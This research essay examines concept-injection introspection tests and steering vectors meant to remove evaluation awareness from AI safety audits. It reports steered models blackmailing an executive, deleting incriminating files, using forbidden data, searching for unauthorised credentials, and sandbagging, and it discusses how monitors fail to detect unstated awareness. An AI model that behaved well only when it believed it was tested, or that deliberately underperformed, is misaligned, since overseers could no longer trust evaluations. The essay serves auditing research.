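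A steered model's answer about whether it detects an injection can be misleading, whether it is "yes" or "no". *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that injection made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to say "yes" to any question, which accounted for all its apparent success at detection. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's written answers denied the injections, although its activations contained clear signals of them that weakened in the last few layers. Telling the model accurately how introspection in AI might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms.

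Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a test that a model can't pass just by becoming more likely to say "yes". The prompt contains ten labelled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model has to name the right position or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, Qwen3-4B named the correct position 54% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 44% and Gemma-3-12B 66%. Guessing among the positions would give 10%. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance.

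These figures slightly overstate the models' performance, because the team kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Llama also gave many false alarms. It named a position in 37% of the runs where nothing had been injected, and in 87% of such runs when the labels were shuffled digits.

The team then traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads. One group of 32, which they call gate heads, affects whether the model reports a change at all. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a run without injection made the models answer "none" more often, even when other heads still carried the location. The other group, one or two heads in a later layer of each model, helps select the position. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from an injection at a second position, the models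 usually reported the second. Redirecting the later heads' attention to a different token also tended to change the answer to match.

This is good evidence that the reports depend on the injected change, but whether they count as introspection is disputed. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, say introspection requires a model to represent its own representations, not just react to them. They found that models can't reliably tell tampering with their activations from odd changes to the input, which suggests a general anomaly detector. The ten-position paper counts anomaly detection as introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way. It also found that writing the concept's name at one of the ten positions, with no injection, rarely led the model to pick that position. But an ordinary word may not be strange enough to trigger an anomaly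 detector, so this result only partly answers the objection.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), a review from December, repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. Models have also learned in training to deny that they have mental states, which makes the results harder to interpret. The strongest candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't test in this way, and Shiller argues that it is now up to researchers with access to show that those models are different.

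### Knowing what caused an action

An auditor needs to know whether a concept affected the model's behaviour, and even perfect detection would not establish this. A model could detect something odd and identify it as the concept of danger, but still be unable to determine whether it had any effect.

Suppose researchers inject a "danger" vector while a model handles two requests, one for yoga advice and one for bomb-making instructions, and the model refuses both. Without the vector, it would have given the yoga advice and still refused the bomb request. A model that can detect only the injected concept will report "danger" both times, while one that can also detect its effect will add that the concept changed the response to the yoga request but not to the bomb request. Researchers can check these reports by running the model without the vector.

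This example is too easy, though, because anyone who reads the transcript and knows that a vector was present could guess that it caused the strange refusal. Song, Lederman and colleagues propose in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection must give information about internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. So the test should use borderline requests, where the vector flips only some decisions and a reader can't tell from the text which ones. It should then compare the model's answers with those of a second model that sees only the transcript.

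Models may be poor at reporting what they would have done otherwise. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations contain little information about this. If so, the model can't simply report the answer and would have to work it out, much as an outsider would.

It would also be unfair to call the steered models in the tool experiments liars for not mentioning the vector, because nobody had told them about it or asked. But they did misstate the reasons for calling the tool, and an auditor can test a model's stated reason without knowing whether the model was steered. If a model says it set the volume because the user wanted the song louder, the auditor can repeat the request and add that the volume is already right. A model acting on that reason should then leave the volume alone. If it sets the volume anyway and gives a new justification, the stated reason probably didn't produce the call.

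## Steering against evaluation awareness in safety tests

A safety test is meant to predict how a model will behave in real use, but good behaviour in the test predicts little if it depends on the model recognising that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model states it.

More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognise, but they are difficult to build, and strong models notice small flaws. Steering seems easier. An auditor builds a vector from the difference between the model's activations in test and non-test contexts, then subtracts it during the test, hoping the model will behave as it would in deployment, and counts how often it misbehaves. For this to work, the vector has to represent recognition of a test, subtracting it has to change little else, and a model that no longer recognises a contrived scenario has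 to act as it would in a real one.

### Awareness that the model doesn't state

Auditors usually measure awareness with a judge model that searches the written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that this gives only a lower bound. They cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute asked the models after each interaction, Opus 4.6 detected 45.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted just 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the older model. Anyone who had read only the transcripts would have thought that awareness was falling. (The question may itself have prompted some of the recognition, so the higher figures don't show what the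 models had noticed earlier.)

Anthropic used the verbalizer from a natural language autoencoder to look for unstated awareness of testing in Claude Mythos Preview during automated audits, in which another model sets up scenarios and plays the user. After the team removed transcripts that openly mentioned testing, 7.6% of the model's remaining turns showed awareness, mostly unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding work at the company showed any. The two sets differ in subject as well as realism, and verbalizers make mistakes, but the gap is large. The model did not score noticeably better on the audit scenarios that produced the most unstated awareness, which is some evidence that the awareness didn't cause its good behaviour.

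Written reasoning may also become a worse guide as models improve. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ranks the model among the best it has tested at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Models trained to show what they recognise

To test whether steering restores deployment behaviour, researchers need a model whose deployment behaviour they already know. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained one for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. The model writes type hints (optional labels for the kinds of data in a Python program) during evaluations but not in deployment, and it treats any contact with a certain fictional evaluation company as an evaluation. According to a summary by Donnelly and colleagues, steering the model towards deployment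 reduced the type hints.

Hua and colleagues took their vector from the model before this training. In the trained model, tests and type hints go together, so a vector made from it might contain the habit of writing type hints. Subtracting that vector could remove the hints even if the model still recognised the test. The earlier model had not learned to write type hints in tests, so this explanation for their disappearance is much less likely. An auditor of a real model can rarely use a version from before the behaviour was learned, because nobody knows at which stage of training the model began to behave differently in tests.

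Donnelly and colleagues trained a model that relies less on a single cue. They gave Qwen3.5-27B about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a family of models that print a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are under evaluation. They then trained the model to stop discussing evaluations or the sign in its reasoning while still printing the sign. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the sign. The vector comes from contrasting prompts that Hua and colleagues wrote. It was the most effective vector that did not harm performance.

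| Test | No steering | Prompt says evaluation | Prompt says not an evaluation | Vector towards evaluation | Vector towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 79.1 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 0.9 | 62.6 | 37.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| WildChat (real user chats) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

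The steering vector worked well where the sign of evaluation awareness was already uncommon, but badly where almost every answer showed it. On MMLU, a plain statement that this was not an evaluation removed the sign almost completely, while the vector left it in nine answers out of ten. An auditor who had tried only the vector might have wrongly concluded that the behaviour hardly depended on awareness.

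The wording also mattered a great deal. Telling the model that it was deployed left the MMLU rate at 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that this statement does not rule out an evaluation, since people also test deployed models. Vectors built by contrasting "evaluation" with "deployment" may have the same weakness.

The model's sign of evaluation awareness mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. It correlated with the original model's remarks that a prompt looked like a test question (0.42), but not with its suspicions about the purpose of a request (−0.09), which were more common on the safety tests. Success or failure with this model is therefore better evidence about exams than about scenarios where an agent could commit blackmail.

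Donnelly and colleagues also used the sign to test how well various tools detect awareness from activations. Across four datasets, the best J-lens reading had a median score of 0.72, the best probe 0.66, and the best activation oracle (a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation) 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5. The contrast that produced the best steering vector scored 0.49 when used as a probe at the same position. All the tools came from the model before its training, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Still, they weren't reliable enough to confirm that steering had removed the awareness in a particular run.

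### Anthropic's steering tests

Since 2025, Anthropic has reported such steering tests in its system cards, the documents it publishes on a new model's abilities and risks.

| Model | Test | Misaligned behaviour after steering away from awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 100 scenarios that invite misconduct | From 0% to at most 8–9% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sabotaging research | From 0% to a few per cent |
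| Sonnet 4.5 | Financial crimes | Stayed at 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Blackmail, sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime | Stayed near zero |
| Opus 4.6 | Automated audits | Moderate increase with one of four vectors |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Automated audits | Moderate increase with all three vectors |

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes tests in which researchers subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time, from the model's activations. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". In one test, the unsteered model mentioned being tested in over 80% of its responses and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the vectors reduced these mentions, but with most of them the model misbehaved in 5% of cases or fewer,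 and with some it still never did.

As a control, the team also steered along ten random autoencoder features, which produced no misconduct. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would have caused misconduct. But the control is a fairer match for the ten chosen features than for the four contrast vectors, because the random features had the same length as the chosen features, while the contrast vectors kept their original, varying lengths.

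The transcripts don't establish why steering changed the model's behaviour. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. With a vector for testing subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic's researchers take this as a hint that unstated awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. They also suggest that steering may have put the model into a mode where it takes every available action, or may have impaired its reasoning.

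In another scenario, the model was forbidden to train on certain user data. When the researchers steered it away from "fake or suspicious content", it wrote that using the data broke the rules, then used it anyway. Steering evidently hadn't removed the information that this was forbidden. If awareness of being tested had been restraining the model, it did so by making the model give that information more weight. Anthropic similarly suggests that recognising a test may remind the model of its principles.

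The researchers also checked whether these features matter when the model isn't steered. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 and looked at those that didn't mention a test. Four of the features that had grown stronger in training weakly predicted which of these responses were misaligned. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on steering, and it suggests that the features account for a small part of the model's good behaviour.

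For Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the controls, building them from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. These controls resemble the awareness vectors more closely than random features do, because they come from real text by the same method. The team subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the typical activation size. Of the four awareness vectors, only the one contrasting an AI in a test with an AI in a conversation clearly increased misaligned behaviour in the audits. The increase was mostly in helping users with harmful requests and obeying harmful system prompts.

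The same vector nearly eliminated stated awareness in the blackmail test, and the model still hardly ever resorted to blackmail. To check whether the model still recognised the test without saying so, the team had an activation oracle describe the activations at 50 random tokens from each response. Steering substantially reduced the share of responses with signs of awareness, but the share remained fairly high. The near-zero blackmail rate therefore doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the scenario was real.

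This check may exaggerate the remaining awareness, because one mention among the 50 tokens was enough to count a response as aware. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test at 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of responses from a model with no awareness. Running the oracle on ordinary conversations would give its actual false alarm rate.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in harmful help. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to assist misuse in deployment than its test results suggest. Alternatively, evaluation awareness may help the model detect suspicious requests, including those from real users. If so, subtracting the vector removes a safeguard that the deployed model would still have. Researchers could decide between these explanations by measuring how often evaluation awareness occurs when real users make harmful requests. Data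 from ordinary coding work isn't enough, because few of those requests are suspicious.

Anthropic used three new vectors for Mythos Preview. The first contrasts agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, the second contrasts monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and the third contrasts agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't. Subtracting each vector increased misaligned behaviour, although the steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it.

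Only the first of these contrasts is about recognising a test. A company can monitor a deployed model, so a model can represent its work as real without representing itself as unobserved. The contrast about observed agents describes a change in behaviour, so its vector may directly affect how the model behaves. Anthropic argued that a direct effect was less likely for the Sonnet 4.5 vectors because their contrast pairs didn't mention good or bad conduct, but that argument is weaker for a contrast that describes a change in behaviour.

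Another experiment on Mythos Preview shows why the misbehaviour rate alone isn't enough to identify a mechanism. In one task, the model tended to search a computer for login credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Steering away from a feature for unsafe code stopped the search because the model no longer considered searching. Moderate steering towards the feature also reduced the search, but because the model judged the task unsafe and refused.

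Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three vectors. Deception and important omissions increased slightly more than in earlier models, but the effect was still modest. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing much more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seemed largely to distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

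### Blackmail and the book on the shelf

In the blackmail test, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to replace it, along with something compromising about that executive. Gurnee and colleagues used a scenario of this kind to test whether the J-lens could be used to remove evaluation awareness rather than detect it. When they ablated the relevant J-lens vectors, the share of responses that stated this awareness fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail rose from none to 13 of 180 runs (about 7%).

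A rise from zero to 13 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the model refrained from blackmail in the other 167 runs, although it had almost stopped mentioning a test. Its restraint in those runs may not depend on awareness, or the awareness may persist in a form that the J-lens doesn't capture. The cause of the 13 cases is also uncertain, since words that suggest a contrived scenario may also suggest something suspicious. Removing an equal number of equally active but unrelated J-lens vectors would show how much blackmail the disruption causes by itself.

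The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team repeated Anthropic's steering method on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that unrelated control vectors could change the blackmail rate about as much as the awareness vectors did. One control vector came from two sentences about a woman placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often said that it was in an evaluation. The article is machine-written and gives no rates, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

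This is a serious problem for the inference, because a bookshelf should have no bearing on blackmail. Researchers can also hide large effects when they average several controls. The order of subtraction in an unrelated pair of sentences is arbitrary, so a control is equally likely to raise or lower the blackmail rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six control vectors change the rate by −30, −12, −5, +8, +15 and +28 percentage points. Their average is less than one point. An awareness vector that adds 25 points looks large next to that average, but one of the controls added more. It is therefore more useful to compare the awareness vector with the spread of the controls than with their average.

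The bookshelf vector may still have affected blackmail by changing evaluation awareness, since it changed how often the model mentioned an evaluation. In that case it was a poor control, because a control should leave awareness unchanged. Alternatively, the vector may have changed how inclined the model was to stop and examine its situation, which would affect both the remarks and the blackmail. Researchers could test this by adding the bookshelf vector while holding an awareness direction at its unsteered value, as in the mediation tests for refusal. If the vector then no longer affected blackmail, awareness would be the more likely explanation.

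According to Smith, the team still thinks Anthropic's experiments are probably detecting real changes of behaviour in tests, but that safety claims based on them need caution. Stronger steering didn't always strengthen the effect in the same direction. One vector could reduce mentions of a test and also reduce misconduct among the responses that didn't mention one. The team also tried vectors that change what the model takes an evaluation to be for, such as testing its abilities instead of its safety. Early results suggested that these worked at least as well. They may disturb the model less, since it doesn't have to ignore obvious signs of a test.

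*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a similar difficulty with Kimi-K2.5, another model with public weights. The paper tested four kinds of contrast from Anthropic's system cards, and only the one between fiction and reality transferred. Steering with that vector changed both awareness and harmfulness, so the result couldn't show whether one change caused the other. A new vector raised or lowered awareness depending on its sign, but reduced harm at every strength. If less awareness made this model more harmful, lowering awareness should have increased harm. Either awareness has a weak effect on harm in Kimi-K2.5, or the vector did something else that outweighed that effect.

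The same work also examined a model trained to behave differently in evaluations, and separated the direction for recognising an evaluation from the direction for choosing how to act. Steering with a recognition direction increased the test behaviour without a proportional increase in remarks about testing, so a model can act on recognition that it doesn't state. Stating it seemed to strengthen the behaviour further. Only stopping a model from writing "this is a test" might therefore change its behaviour without removing the recognition.

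### Recognising a test and underperforming on it

A model that recognises a test could also deliberately underperform to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be most dangerous on tests of skills such as weapons development. The worry is reasonable because models can often tell when they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that linear probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes also classified existing safety tests as evaluations, which suggests that the model represents these tests as artificial.

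A model may recognise a test and still do its best on it. Anthropic subtracted its awareness vectors from Opus 4.6 during two sets of practical biology questions, and also tried refusal vectors in case the model was holding back on questions that seemed dangerous. Neither changed its accuracy significantly. If awareness had been suppressing correct answers, subtracting the awareness vectors should have raised accuracy, provided that steering removed enough of the awareness and didn't impair the model enough to cancel the gain.

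A small preliminary experiment on Llama-3.1-8B separated detection from causation more directly. The experimenter built a direction from questions that appeared in both evaluation and deployment framings, with the format held constant. At layer 12, the direction distinguished evaluation from deployment in new framings with a score of 0.90. At layer 24, it scored 0.99 on the original framings but only 0.64 on new ones, about the same as the controls. The layer 24 direction had apparently captured the particular phrases used to mark an evaluation.

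In a model instructed to underperform, steering along the layer-12 direction changed accuracy by less than two percentage points between the strongest negative and strongest positive settings, no more than steering along 24 random directions. At layer 24, accuracy moved by 11 points, but the opposite way from what was intended, and again no more than with random vectors. The direction also did not predict which questions the model would deliberately get wrong.

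The steering was very weak and hardly changed the model's output on harmless prompts, so stronger steering might have had an effect. The instruction to underperform is a bigger limitation, because it gave the model sufficient reason to fail whether or not it recognised a test. A better subject would be a model that learned in training to underperform only in tests, without any instruction in the prompt. Even so, the result shows why an auditor can't assume that a probe that accurately identifies tests also detects sandbagging.

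### Showing that lost awareness caused the change

If a model starts to misbehave when an auditor subtracts an awareness vector, the auditor should first rule out that other vectors would have done the same. This takes many control vectors made from contrast pairs, applied in both directions and matched for dose as in Luo and colleagues' sycophancy test. The awareness vector's effect should lie well outside the spread of the controls' effects. Vectors for neighbouring concepts, such as suspicion, caution or fiction, are the most demanding controls. If one of them has the same effect, the auditor has learned that something in that family of concepts matters, but not that awareness of a test is responsible.

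The auditor also needs evidence that awareness fell. A drop in stated awareness isn't enough, as the blackmail check on Opus 4.6 suggests. The auditor can easily ask the model afterwards whether the scenario was a test, but the steering has to stay on while it answers, and the questions should include some where the right answer is "no". A reading from the activations is stronger evidence if it comes from a tool built on other data and tested on new kinds of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes such a test, which projects activations from an unfamiliar dataset onto each vector and measures how well the result separates test prompts from non-test prompts. It plots the absolute distance from chance, which is a good way to locate information. The sign matters for steering, however, because subtracting a vector that separates the prompts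 the wrong way round would increase awareness.

An auditor can also run a check without a steering vector by changing the prompt. Donnelly and colleagues' model responded strongly when told it was not being evaluated, but a more capable model may not believe this, and some may find it suspicious. It is better to remove whatever gave the test away. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, awareness depended more on the plausibility of the task than on the realism of the scenario, and deleting instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Such edits can affect behaviour in other ways, since a model that isn't told to reflect may be less careful. The auditor therefore also needs control edits that change the prompt by a similar amount but leave the signs of a test in place.

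The two methods can fail in different ways, so their agreement is worth more than either result alone.

| Steering away from awareness | Prompt without signs of a test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More misbehaviour | More misbehaviour | Recognising the test had been restraining the model |
| More misbehaviour | No change | The vector has side effects, or the new prompt still looks like a test |
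| No change | More misbehaviour | Steering left the recognition in place, or the new prompt changed something else |
| No change | No change | Good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the test, provided that awareness fell in both cases |

Agreement across individual scenarios would be even stronger evidence. If awareness is the cause, misbehaviour should tend to rise most in the scenarios where steering lowers awareness most, and the same scenarios should respond to changes in the prompt.

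Even then, the steered rate isn't the deployment rate, because a deployed model may sometimes mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic allows that this could happen more often in high-stakes work than in the coding sessions it examined. If q is the share of comparable real situations in which the model suspects a test, then

rate in deployment = q × (rate when aware) + (1 − q) × (rate when unaware)

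A hypothetical model might never misbehave when it suspects a test, misbehave 8% of the time when it doesn't, and suspect a test in 30% of real cases. It would then misbehave in 5.6% of real cases, which is 8% of the remaining 70%. The 8% has to come from steering that removes the awareness and does nothing else, and the 30% must be measured in real use, where a model's suspicions are as hard to detect as they are in tests.
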